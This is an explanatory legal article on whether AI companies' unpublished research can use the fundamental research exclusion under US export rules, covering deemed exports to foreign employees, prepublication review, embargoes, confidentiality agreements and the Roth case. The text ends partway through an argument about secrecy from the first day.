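# Whether AI Companies' Unpublished Research Qualifies for the Fundamental Research Exclusion in US Export Controls

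## How US export controls reach knowledge shared inside a company

US export controls are federal rules on what people and companies may send abroad. They cover information as well as goods, including some information that never leaves the country. When someone in the United States shows certain technology or source code to a foreign national, US law treats the disclosure as an export to that person's home country. Export lawyers call this a deemed export. Defence contractors, chip makers and research universities have worked under the rule for decades, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* pointed out in July 2026. AI companies had less reason to study the rule while they published much of their research, because research intended for open publication falls outside the controls.

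Suppose a researcher at an AI company in San Francisco is an Indian citizen on a work visa. In her first week, she opens the repository that holds the training code for an unreleased model. The company does not intend to publish the code. Nothing has crossed a border, and everyone involved works for the same employer. Has the company exported anything to India?

An AI company that shares unpublished research with a foreign employee has probably exported it under US rules, but it probably didn't need a licence. The rules cover many transfers that don't require one.

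### The Act, the regulations and the agency

According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the President to regulate exports of technologies and other items, and directs him to do so mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce may keep a list of controlled items, require licences for them, and pursue civil and criminal violations. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this work under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

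*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a law journal note on AI and the 2018 Act, describes two other regimes that operate alongside the EAR. The Treasury runs economic sanctions, and the State Department controls weapons and related technical data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The EAR cover what remains, mainly "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products that also have military, terrorist or law-enforcement applications.

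Only a few parts of the EAR matter for a researcher reading code. Part 734 defines the scope of the regulations. Part 774 contains the Commerce Control List, which lists specifically controlled items. Part 744 adds restrictions based on who will use an item and for what, and part 740 contains licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without applying for a licence. Part 736 ties these together in ten general prohibitions. Exports are allowed by default, and an export breaks the rules only if it falls under one of the ten prohibitions and the exporter has no licence, no exception and no basis for concluding that the export needs no licence.

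### Technology, software and source code

The regulations apply to "items", which BIS's *Part 772* of the EAR defines as commodities, software and technology. Most of the current wording on technology, release and foreign persons comes from a rule that BIS (2016) issued to clarify the EAR and bring them closer to the ITAR.

Technology, in this sense, is information needed to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. It can take any form, including a blueprint, a table of settings or a spoken remark. Congress's shorter definition in the U.S. Code also covers information in intangible form.

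Software is a collection of one or more programs fixed in some tangible medium. Source code is "a convenient expression of one or more processes" that a programming system can turn into object code, the form a machine can execute. For ordinary programs, engineers write and read the source code, and the computer runs the object code.

Training code for an AI model is clearly source code. Much of a lab's other know-how looks like technology, including which data to mix in what proportions, which settings kept a large training run stable, and why the team dropped one architecture for another. A colleague who explains these things at a whiteboard is sharing information needed to develop a model, and a model together with the program that runs it fits the definition of software reasonably well. The classification of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is less clear. When BIS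 briefly gave certain weights their own list entry, it classified them as technology.

The definition of technology covers only "necessary" information, which excludes some of what a company keeps confidential. For example, nobody needs the launch date or the hiring budget to build a model, even if the company guards them as closely as its training data. BIS's *Part 734* provides that information outside the definition is not subject to the EAR, with an exception for the anti-boycott rules. Much of what an AI company keeps secret is therefore not subject to export controls.

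Under one of the notes to the definition, BIS treats an existing item with a modified design as a new item, and the know-how behind the change as technology for that new item. This seems to mean that publishing a full account of last year's model does not count as publishing the unreported changes that a lab made to produce this year's.

### Deemed exports and foreign persons

An export is ordinarily a shipment or transmission out of the United States. BIS also counts releasing or otherwise transferring technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Congress included the same extension in the 2018 Act's definition of "export", so the rule no longer rests on an agency's reading of an older statute. The rule does not cover object code. If a foreign employee runs a compiled program in a California office, no one has exported it to her country, but emailing the same program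 to her in Bangalore would be an export in the ordinary sense.

BIS justifies the rule in its *Deemed Export FAQs* by arguing that nothing discloses design know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor. The agency also says that it does not regulate hiring. A company may employ anyone who has the right to work, but may need a licence to show that person a particular piece of technology.

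An individual is a "foreign person" if they are not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a protected individual, a group that includes refugees and people with asylum. An engineer on a work visa is therefore a foreign person, as are visiting tourists, students and diplomats. The term also covers foreign governments and companies that are neither incorporated nor organised in the US.

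Green-card holders fall outside the rule because the definition depends on a person's current legal status in the United States, not birthplace. This is consistent with how BIS treats other recipients, for whom a deemed export goes to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For a permanent US resident, that country is ordinarily the United States, so the disclosure has no foreign destination. The effect inside a company can look arbitrary. If a manager shows the same file to two engineers from Shanghai, one with a green card and one with a work visa, only the disclosure to the visa holder is an export to China. Applying for a green card makes no difference until the government grants it.

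The card also does not help when the first engineer is abroad, because the provision a company relies on covers only transfers between two people both in the United States. If the manager sends him the file while he is visiting Toronto, the file leaves the country, so the transfer is an export to Canada unless the company has encrypted the file end to end in the way BIS prescribes.

The choice of country matters because licence requirements vary by destination. BIS gives the example of an Indian citizen, a permanent resident of the United Kingdom, who comes to work in the United States. A release to her counts as a release to the UK. The same is true if she becomes a British citizen and keeps her Indian passport, because the most recent citizenship generally governs. Where someone's status is uncertain, BIS considers family, professional, financial and employment ties. BIS gave these answers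 before 2013, but the current wording of part 734 follows the same approach.

### The four questions

Whether a company needs a licence to show something to a foreign colleague depends on four questions, which are best taken in this order:

1. Is the information subject to the EAR?
2. Does a list entry, an end-use or end-user rule, or a letter from BIS require a licence for it?
3. Has someone released it to a foreign person?
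4. Does a licence exception, or a licence that BIS has issued, cover that release?

A "no" to any of the first three ends the inquiry, and so does a "yes" to the last.

Every item in the United States is **subject to the EAR** by default, whoever made it. BIS excludes published information, the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, the contents of patents, teaching in a university's catalogue courses, and items that another agency controls exclusively. An item that is not subject to the EAR may still be controlled. Technical data about a missile, for example, is excluded because the State Department controls it, more strictly, under the ITAR.

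A company mostly has to decide for itself whether its research is subject to the EAR. BIS is the only agency responsible for making that determination, and it will issue advisory opinions and classify items on request. But BIS also states in the same part of the regulations that nobody may rely on those opinions and classifications as determinations that an item is subject to the EAR. If a lab asks BIS which list entry describes its code, the answer may simply assume that the code is subject to the EAR.

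BIS explicitly warns against confusing being subject to the EAR with needing a licence. An item that is subject to the EAR needs a licence only if another part of the regulations requires one, usually the Commerce Control List. Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 4E091, the former entry for model weights. The first digit gives one of ten categories, such as 4 for computers, and the letter gives the type of item, with D for software and E for technology. BIS created 4E091 in January 2025, stopped enforcing it that May and, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports, formally removed it on 19 November 2026.

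Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list falls into a residual class called EAR99. Most EAR99 items need no licence for most destinations, but the rules on end uses and end users still apply, as Cremean notes. People in the trade sometimes use "EAR99" to mean "uncontrolled", which is wrong.

Two of BIS's examples show how those rules work. In one, a company wants to hire an Indian engineer who used to work for an organisation on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. BIS replies that the company may hire him and needs a licence only for listed technology that would require one for export to India. In the other, a visitor is on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List, and the company wants to discuss proprietary technology with him that could be exported to India without a licence. BIS requires a licence for this discussion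 because the visitor still works for the organisation, so sharing technology with him counts as sharing it with his employer. The restriction on his employer covers any technology subject to the EAR, listed or not.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on specified transactions by sending a company what officials call an is-informed letter. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public notice or comment period, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China before it sent one to the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 about two of its models. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS based the letter on part 744, and it did not depend on any list entry for those models.

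A **release** requires that technology or source code be revealed to a foreign person through inspection or an oral or written exchange. Reading training code line by line is a very clear case. Merely using a model that the code produced is a much more doubtful one.

If a planned release is subject to a licence requirement, the company needs either a licence or an exception that covers the release. Exceptions exist for some controlled technology when the recipient comes from a partner country. According to Just Security, there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals, so a company generally has to apply to BIS for a licence before releasing listed technology to them.

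The code that the researcher in San Francisco read is in the United States and the company has not published it, so it is subject to the EAR. She has read it, so the company has released it to her, and that release is a deemed export to India. If no list entry describes the code, it is EAR99, and the company needed no licence unless she has ties to a listed organisation or an end-use rule or letter applies.

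### Why secrecy raises the question

The researcher's case shows why a company that loses the fundamental research exclusion does not automatically have to seek licences for its foreign staff. For unpublished research that would otherwise qualify, losing the exclusion is necessary but not sufficient for a licence requirement under the EAR. The company still has to ask whether anything requires a licence, whether a release has occurred and whether an exception applies, and the answers depend on facts that have little to do with publication.

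The exclusion still matters. New list entries and is-informed letters do not apply to research that is outside the EAR, although BIS separately controls some activities of US persons, such as support for nuclear weapons or for certain foreign military-intelligence users. If research is subject to the EAR, whether it can be shared freely depends on what the list currently covers and whether BIS has sent a letter. An engineer may notice no difference day to day, but the government can impose a licence requirement on research subject to the EAR the same day it decides to.

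When a lab published its methods, they usually fell outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), so nobody had to work out how BIS would classify a training recipe. Frontier AI companies now hold back much of what they learn about building their models. Under BIS's rules, when a company decides to keep research results restricted or proprietary, technology and software that would otherwise be within the scope of the EAR become subject to it. The code repositories and design discussions behind an unreleased model are therefore largely subject to the EAR, and a company with foreign researchers on the project routinely makes deemed exports by sharing this material with them. Nearly all of these exports are made without a licence, which is lawful as long as no control-list entry, end-use rule or BIS letter applies.

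## What the fundamental research exclusion requires of a company

A company can use the fundamental research exclusion only for results that its researchers are free to publish. Working for a business that hopes to profit from the research does not affect whether their results qualify. Eligibility depends heavily on whether someone at the company can read a finished paper and decide to keep its contents secret.

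BIS explains in an FAQ that the Entity List's licence requirements cannot apply to a collaboration that stays within fundamental research. By that reasoning, a company could discuss qualifying results even with a visitor from a listed organisation.

### The 1985 directive

The exclusion goes back to a Cold War argument about universities. US officials believed that the Eastern Bloc was acquiring American technology to strengthen its armed forces, and that a small part of its intelligence effort targeted university and federal laboratory research. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of whether scientific information needed controls. The panel, led by former Cornell president Dale Corson, found that a significant amount of US technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities or open scientific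 communication.

President Reagan set the policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded research, the funding agency was to classify it rather than invent lesser restrictions, and was to consider classification before awarding the money. The directive's rationale was that American science depends on a free exchange of ideas, and that the country's security depends partly on its science. When it announced the policy, the White House (1985) also acknowledged a widespread concern that efforts to keep technology from adversaries could restrain that exchange.

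Reagan's directive allowed restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", and export controls rest on statutes, so classification was not necessarily the only way to restrict research. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum left the administration a loophole for renewing controls. Three decades later, a commenter told BIS that classification was the only permissible way to restrict government-funded research. BIS replied in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that this was incorrect, because it can also control unclassified technology under the EAR.

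The directive covers only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, and it distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. It therefore doesn't cover research that an AI company funds itself. Any protection for that research comes from the EAR, in which BIS adopted the concept and applied it more widely.

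### The current rule, element by element

The exclusion is in section 734.8 of the EAR, BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, and its wording dates from 2016. The law firm Mayer Brown warned in *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) that recent government actions may be narrowing the exclusion in practice where a project or collaborator presents elevated security risks. BIS has not announced a narrower text. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) amended other provisions of part 734 in November 2026, but the summary of that rule covers chips, data centres and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, not fundamental research.

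The research must be in science, engineering or mathematics, a condition that machine learning research easily meets. BIS added mathematics in 2016 after one of its technical advisory committees asked for a broader definition. It also dropped the older references to "basic and applied" research, reasoning that they added words without changing the result. A company therefore does not have to show that its work is basic.

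**Results that are ordinarily published.** The research must be of a kind whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly within the research community. BIS does not specify whose practice counts. If the field's practice counts, a paper on a new training method probably qualifies even at a secretive company, because researchers elsewhere regularly publish such papers. If the company's own practice counts, a lab that no longer publishes anything about training large models does not meet this requirement. The wording fits the first reading better, since it describes a type of research and does not mention an employer. But the field's practice can change, and if every company able to train the largest models keeps its results secret, it becomes hard to argue that research of that type is ordinarily published.

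BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* still distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. That wording comes from the 1985 directive and is no longer in the regulation, although BIS maintained in 2016 that its shorter definition had the same scope. A project to prepare the next model for sale looks more like industrial development than research, and a company would struggle to bring all of it within the exclusion. A single paper from the project is a better candidate. BIS says in the same FAQ answer that research intended for publication counts as fundamental research even if no journal accepts it.

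The researchers must not have accepted restrictions on the research "for proprietary or national security reasons". BIS first suggested the word "non-proprietary", but twenty commenters objected, most of them because they found it vague. BIS then adopted the longer phrase, which commenters had offered.

**Intent to publish.** BIS treats results as intended for publication "to the extent" that the researchers are free to publish them "without restriction". A scientist who needs a vice-president's permission to publish is not free in this sense, even if they want to publish. The words "to the extent" also mean that a company can split a project. If it lets a team publish a new method but withholds the training code, the method can be outside the EAR while the code remains subject to it.

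The exclusion covers what arises during the research or results from it, but not technology or software that was already subject to the EAR when the researchers received it. Suppose an AI company gives a visiting academic its unpublished training code for an experiment and promises that she may publish whatever she finds. Her findings can qualify for the exclusion, but the code she received does not.

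A researcher's findings may take the form of code. BIS's 2015 proposal limited the exclusion to "technology", and thirty-two commenters objected, some arguing that scientists can write up a finding in a computer language as well as in a natural one. BIS agreed and added "software" to the final rule. It refused to add commodities, so the exclusion does not cover a prototype chip that comes out of fundamental research.

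### Companies are eligible

Section 734.8 implies that company research can qualify. Its note on when restricted results become subject to the EAR refers to a decision by "a researcher, institution or company". Including companies would make little sense if their results were already subject to the EAR.

BIS had said the same more directly in the official questions and answers it used to print with the regulations. In answer D(8), BIS wrote that fundamental research takes place in industry and federal laboratories as well as universities, and that the intent and freedom to publish identify research as fundamental, whatever the institution.

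BIS presumes that university research is fundamental, and eleven commenters on its 2015 proposal asked it to keep that presumption in the regulation. BIS declined because the presumption does not affect the outcome, which depends only on whether the research meets the criteria. A company lacks even this small advantage and has to show that its own arrangements meet the criteria.

A company may do fundamental research, but it cannot claim the exclusion for results it has decided to keep secret. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that proprietary information and confidential test results generally would not qualify for the exclusions in either the EAR or the ITAR, which is consistent with BIS's position.

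### The industrial laser researcher

Until September 2016, section 734.8 had separate paragraphs for research at universities, federal laboratories and businesses. Companies had to satisfy paragraph (d), headed "Corporate research". BIS treated research by a company's scientists as fundamental "at such time and to the extent that" they were free to make the results public "without restriction or delay" based on proprietary concerns or specific national security controls. The paragraph allowed the company to review papers for patent problems and for proprietary information that it had given the researchers.

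BIS illustrated the paragraph with a case in questions D(9) and D(10). A researcher studies high-powered lasers in the central basic-research laboratory of an industrial corporation, which requires him to submit his results for review before he publishes them. He would like to compare results with a scientific colleague from Vietnam who is about to visit the United States, and the question is whether he needs a licence to do so.

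BIS answered that he probably did need a license. The answer depended on the purpose of the company's review, even though his laboratory did basic research and he apparently hoped to publish. If the company checked only that a paper would not compromise patent rights or reveal proprietary information it had supplied, his results might count as fundamental research, and he might be able to discuss them freely. If the review was meant to let the company withhold results, they were subject to the EAR. BIS was presumably thinking of listed laser technology when it wrote "license", because information can be subject to the EAR without requiring one.

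Question D(10) keeps the same lasers, laboratory and visitor, but the researcher has now been through the review, and the company has given up its power to stop him from publishing anything he wants to discuss. He has not yet published any of it. BIS answered that the information was not subject to the EAR, provided that he could make it public without restriction or delay.

In D(7), BIS said that a researcher's work no longer qualifies for the exclusion if a corporate sponsor's review will include considering whether to hold the new results as trade secrets. This applies whatever the sponsor eventually decides, and even if the sponsor would need the researcher's voluntary cooperation to keep the results secret. BIS summed up the test as one of the "actual and intended openness of research results".

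An AI company's employee can be in the same position as the laser researcher. If she studies how a language model represents facts, and a committee can withhold her paper because the finding is too useful to competitors, her results are subject to the EAR until the committee approves them. She may still be able to discuss them with a Vietnamese colleague without a licence, because her subject may not be on any control list.

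### What the old answers are worth now

The questions and answers were printed in the Code of Federal Regulations as a supplement to part 734 until BIS removed them in 2016. Thirty commenters opposed the removal. Their reasons included that the answers were legally binding in the Code, that they would carry less weight on a website, and that BIS could more easily change its interpretations outside the rulemaking process. BIS replied that the answers were "illustrative rather than regulatory", and that none of the thirty had identified a substantive provision missing from the regulations themselves. It promised to put all the content into FAQs on its website.

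BIS had introduced the answers as "only illustrative, not comprehensive" and had warned that it would judge cases with materially different facts under the regulations. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the current text of part 734, refers readers to the FAQs on BIS's website with almost the same caveat.

A company can cite the laser case as good evidence of how BIS understands the exclusion, but not as a binding rule. D(9) and D(10) cite the corporate research paragraph, which no longer exists, and D(10) repeats its words about delay. But D(7) relies on openness and the purpose of a review, and both ideas remain in the current text. BIS also said that it did not intend the 2016 revision to change the scope of section 734.8, so it is difficult to argue that a trade-secret review stopped counting against the exclusion that year.

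### Embargoes and the right to refuse

The 2016 rule replaced the separate paragraphs for each type of employer with one set of criteria. BIS had first proposed keeping the condition that researchers be able to publish without "restriction or delay". A commenter pointed out that publication is very often late for reasons unrelated to the content or sensitivity of the results, and that the condition could deprive many researchers of the exclusion. BIS agreed and removed "or delay", explaining that the key point "is that the researcher is able to publish without restriction."

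One AI company might let its researchers publish everything, but only six months after they finish the work, so that its own products can use the ideas first. Another might have no waiting period but allow a research director to block any paper.

The second company's research does not qualify while the director can still refuse publication. Its researchers are not free to publish, even though the director approves most papers. The deletion of "or delay" does not help this company, because a power to refuse publication is a restriction.

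The first company can point out that its researchers know they will be able to publish, that nobody can stop them, and that BIS deliberately removed the word that would have counted against them. But the commenter who persuaded BIS to remove it was talking about delays unrelated to the content of the research, such as a slow journal or a co-author on leave. A six-month embargo to stay ahead of competitors is a delay for proprietary reasons. Two other parts of the section also count against the company. BIS allows a patent review only if it causes "no more than a temporary delay", which would be an odd condition if delays never mattered. BIS also provides, in a note to paragraph (b), that restricted research will qualify once the restrictions "have expired or have been removed". A restriction that can expire presumably has a time limit, as an embargo does.

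The safer view is that results remain subject to the EAR during a commercial embargo. Once the embargo ends, the researchers are free to publish and the results can qualify for the exclusion, even if the paper is still unpublished. A delay for reasons other than secrecy, such as waiting for a conference deadline, should not disqualify the results.

### Which reviews are harmless

BIS accepts two kinds of prepublication review that a company might run. The first is a review solely to protect patent rights, if it delays publication only temporarily. The company may hold a paper while its lawyers file a patent application, because an inventor who publishes first can lose the patent. The second is a review by a research sponsor solely to make sure that a paper does not inadvertently reveal proprietary information that the sponsor gave the researchers.

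An employer may probably still check its own employees' papers in this way, although a strict reader could conclude otherwise because the current text uses "sponsor" where the old corporate paragraph used "the company". BIS said it was merging provisions with the same criteria and keeping the scope, and an employer that pays for research is a sponsor in the ordinary sense of the word.

Separating the information a company supplied from the results its researchers produced is harder. A company may tell an employee to remove the size of its computing cluster from a paper, because she did not discover that number. But if it removes her finding that a certain mix of training data works better, it cannot claim the exclusion for that finding. In an AI company, one team's unpublished result in March becomes another team's starting point in April, so a reviewer can honestly describe much of a later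 paper as information the company supplied. The more of a paper the reviewers remove on this ground, the less of the work the exclusion covers, because the supplied material remains subject to the EAR.

Both provisions use the word "solely," so BIS does not accept a review in which a committee checks for patents and also asks whether competitors would benefit. This is true even if the second question takes only five minutes and the company calls the process a patent review.

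AI companies also hold papers back for safety reasons, such as when a paper describes a way to get dangerous instructions out of a model. BIS has no provision for this. The definition of fundamental research excludes work whose researchers have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons, and a company could argue that its safety reasons are neither. But the researchers must also be free to publish "without restriction", and that requirement covers restrictions imposed for any reason. A safety committee that can only advise leaves the researchers free to publish, but one that can block a paper probably makes its results subject to the EAR, even if it acts in the public interest. This is awkward because a company that takes more care over what it publishes brings more of its research under export controls.

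A company that voluntarily submits a paper to a US government agency for review can still meet the intent-to-publish condition if it releases the research consistently with the review and any resulting controls.

### Does a confidentiality agreement count?

An ordinary employment contract at a technology company forbids the employee to disclose confidential information, often defined to include whatever she creates at work. BIS doesn't mention such agreements in section 734.8 or in its old answers on corporate research, so their effect on the exclusion depends on the general wording, which supports two readings.

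On the strict reading, the contract is an accepted restriction because the employee has signed a promise not to publish without permission, and her employer wanted that promise for proprietary reasons. Answer D(7) supports this reading. In it, BIS treated a sponsor's intention to consider secrecy as enough to disqualify the research, even where the sponsor could not enforce secrecy alone. An employer with a confidentiality agreement has more power to enforce secrecy than that sponsor had. Nearly all company research would then start out subject to the EAR, and particular results would stop being subject to it only when the company cleared them for publication, as in the second half of the laser case.

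On the lenient reading, an employee's confidentiality agreement does not by itself disqualify her research. BIS provides that results become subject to the EAR "once a decision is made" to keep them restricted or proprietary, which suggests a decision about those particular results. Every new employee signs the agreement in her first week, before the research exists, so signing it is hardly such a decision. BIS also lets companies protect the proprietary information they supply to researchers, and a confidentiality agreement is the normal way to do that. Finally, BIS has written that industry performs fundamental research, which would be strange if signing such an agreement disqualified all of an employee's later work.

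The strict reading is stronger where the agreement covers new results and the company has made no commitment to publish them. An employee who cannot publish until someone permits it is hard to describe as "free to publish." The lenient reading works where the company has given permission in advance, for example by telling a team in writing that they may publish all the results of a project, subject only to a patent check and a check for information that the company supplied. The team would then be free to publish from the first day, and the general agreement would still protect everything else. A company that relies on the exclusion for unpublished work without such a commitment is taking a risk.

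### The ITAR and the Roth case

Companies have a much weaker claim to the exclusion under the State Department's ITAR. The University of South Florida's *Fundamental Research*, a guide for its research administrators, explains that the ITAR limit fundamental research to accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, while the EAR allow it to take place elsewhere. The ITAR also treat fundamental research as part of the "public domain", so even a university's unpublished results may not qualify unless the responsible government agency has approved their release. The State Department proposed revisions in 2015, and eleven commenters complained to BIS that the two agencies would have different standards for prepublication review. State left its fundamental research provision unchanged when BIS revised the EAR in 2016.

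Most AI research is not military technical data, so most AI companies can usually ignore the difference, but it matters when they test models for dangerous knowledge. According to Lawfare, even an informal conversation with a foreign national about how a model could help weaponise anthrax could be an export under the ITAR. A company that planned to publish such work could not rely on the fundamental research provision, because a company is not a university.

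Working at a university did not protect J. Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, from export controls. Roth worked on an Air Force project to develop plasma actuators, which help control an aircraft's flight, for small military drones. Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a company in which he held a minority stake, had the contract, which barred foreign nationals from the project. Roth nevertheless used a Chinese graduate student, Xin Dai, who gained access to the project's weekly technical reports. When Roth proposed replacing Dai with an Iranian student, the university's export control officer looked into the project. Roth told her that the subject was in the public domain. She concluded that the data were controlled and warned him not to take anything from the project's second phase abroad, but he then travelled to China with a project report and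 electronic files.

A jury convicted Roth in 2008 of conspiracy, fifteen counts of illegal export and one of wire fraud, and the court sentenced him to 48 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. The Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions in *United States v. Roth* (2011), in an opinion by Judge Martin. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October, as Export Law Blog reported in *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Roth Appeal* (2011).

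The court never discussed the fundamental research exclusion, so its opinion is weaker evidence about the exclusion than the facts might suggest. Roth argued that his data were not yet military because the next tests would use a commercially available aircraft. Martin rejected this argument, reasoning that the ITAR cover every stage of a defence project, including research, when the final goal is a military drone. The court also held that prosecutors had to prove only that Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, not that he knew the items were on the State Department's list of defence articles.

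The case does show what accepting a restriction can look like. Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie pointed out in *Government's Trial Brief* that Roth had signed a subcontract with an export-control clause directly above the signatures. They also based charges on a draft conference paper that contained project data. Roth had Dai email it to him in China, and later considered submitting it for publication. An intention to publish was not enough when Roth had already given up the freedom to do so in the contract. The same contract would be a problem under the EAR, where BIS lists restrictions on the participation of non-US citizens as an example of specific national security controls. An AI company that accepts such a clause in a defence contract should not expect the exclusion to cover the resulting work while the restrictions remain.

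### Basic scientific research outside the United States

Other countries use a different test. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which the United States and other governments agree on common control lists, exempts "basic scientific research" from its technology controls, and the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation has the same exemption. Both define it as experimental or theoretical work undertaken mainly to learn the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts, and not primarily aimed at a practical goal. The definition depends on the purpose of the work, not on whether the researchers are free to publish. A company's private study of why neural networks generalise to new data might therefore qualify in Europe but remain subject to the EAR in California. A project to make a commercial model cheaper to train would probably fail the European test because its aim is practical,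 even if the company had promised its researchers that they could publish all of it.

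## How a lab loses the exclusion when it stops publishing

The leading AI companies publish much less about how they train their models than they did a few years ago. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces this change at OpenAI, which described GPT-3 in a long research paper. Its technical report on GPT-4 covered capabilities, limitations and safety work, but left out the architecture, parameter count, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. For later models, including the GPT-5 series, OpenAI has published a mix of system cards, launch posts and model pages.

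Results that a company keeps secret do not qualify for the fundamental research exclusion. It is less clear when a result loses the exclusion, especially if nobody at the company ever planned to publish it.

### What the labs disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by a team of mostly university researchers, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about their flagship models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. This may be partly because the team replaced or tightened many indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, but some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before.

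Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model, including data, computing power and training methods. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most three of those 34 points. The table shows the share of available points that four large US developers earned on selected topics.

| Topic | OpenAI (o3) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | Meta (Llama 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 8% | 25% | 33% | 33% |
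| Size, composition and availability of the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Computing power | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% |
| Basic model information, including architecture | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Safety measures in the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% |

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a good deal about their models' risks and what they had done to reduce them, but almost nothing about how they trained the models. Google's scores show a weaker version of the same pattern. Meta, which released the weights of Llama 4, was much more open about the model itself but scored zero for safety measures. The scores cover models from the first half of 2025, and the companies have since released newer ones. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (November 2026) still relied on the 2025 scores, and noted that many companies did not share even a model's size or architecture.

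Meta publishes the type of hardware and the number of processor hours used for each Llama release, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026). Google publishes the energy that a typical Gemini prompt uses, but not the emissions from training. Meta has become less specific about its training data. It named the data sources for the first Llama model and the proportion sampled from each, but gave only broader descriptions in its reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

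That comparison comes from *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), which checked the documents behind 41 model releases against 24 of the index's indicators. The 27 releases with open weights met an average of 5.19 indicators, and none included the training code or enough information to replicate the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) likewise found no data recipe in any of sixteen notable open releases. However, all 14 fully open releases in Islam and Zaman's sample included training code and replicable data. A company can cite these to argue that research on training is of a type that people ordinarily publish, although the models are much smaller than those of the frontier labs.

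Google DeepMind reportedly restricts papers as well as model documentation. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report, citing seven current and former scientists, that the company had introduced stricter vetting of research and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that researchers needed several approvals before publishing and that the company wanted to stay ahead of competitors. Google researchers had published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2017. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one current researcher told the Financial Times, according to an excerpt on Slashdot.

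Few people at private AI companies write papers. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) reports on a study by John Ioannidis and his team at Stanford, who looked for papers led by staff of the 317 AI start-ups that had been worth more than a billion dollars at some point up to 2025. More than half of the companies had none. OpenAI's papers received almost 40% of all the citations in the study, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies announce much of their work, so it understates what they make public. Still, it suggests that most employees of these companies produce results that never reach a journal or conference.

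Companies still regularly publish papers on safety and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but even these papers usually leave something out. Wan and colleagues found no company that had released the code and prompts needed to reproduce its tests of a model's safety measures. If a company is keeping that code confidential, the code remains subject to the EAR after the paper is published.

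### What counts as a decision

Under Note 2 to section 734.8(a), research results become subject to the EAR once someone decides to keep them restricted or proprietary, if they fall within the general scope of the regulations.

The decision doesn't have to take any particular form, and BIS does not specify how senior the person making it must be. A board resolution would count, and a team leader's instruction to leave a table of settings out of a paper presumably would too. Labelling a code repository as a trade secret is a fairly clear example of such a decision.

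A lab does not lose the exclusion merely by failing to publish. Researchers often abandon results because an experiment was dull or someone changed jobs. A result that nobody has written up can stay outside the EAR for years, provided that the researchers are free to publish it at any time without asking permission.

BIS writes that results "become" subject to the EAR, which implies that they were not subject to it before. A company that has given a team real permission to publish therefore does not lose the exclusion merely because it could withdraw that permission later. The exclusion never applied if the team has to ask for permission before publishing.

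The note does not make the change retroactive. Suppose a company explains a method to a Chinese engineer in March, while its team is free to publish it, and decides in June to keep it secret. The March conversation would not be a deemed export, but explaining the method to a second Chinese engineer in July would be.

The condition about general scope matters for labs with staff abroad. Outside the United States, the EAR cover US-origin items and some foreign-made items that depend on US technology. If Google DeepMind's researchers in London develop a training method without US-origin technology and keep it secret, the method may not be subject to the EAR until someone sends it to California.

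### Secrecy from the first day

Most of a frontier lab's training know-how probably never goes through such a change. A new employee joins a project whose code is already confidential, and nobody holds a meeting to consider publishing it. The company might argue that Note 2 does not apply because nobody has made a decision about these particular results, and that they therefore remain outside the EAR.

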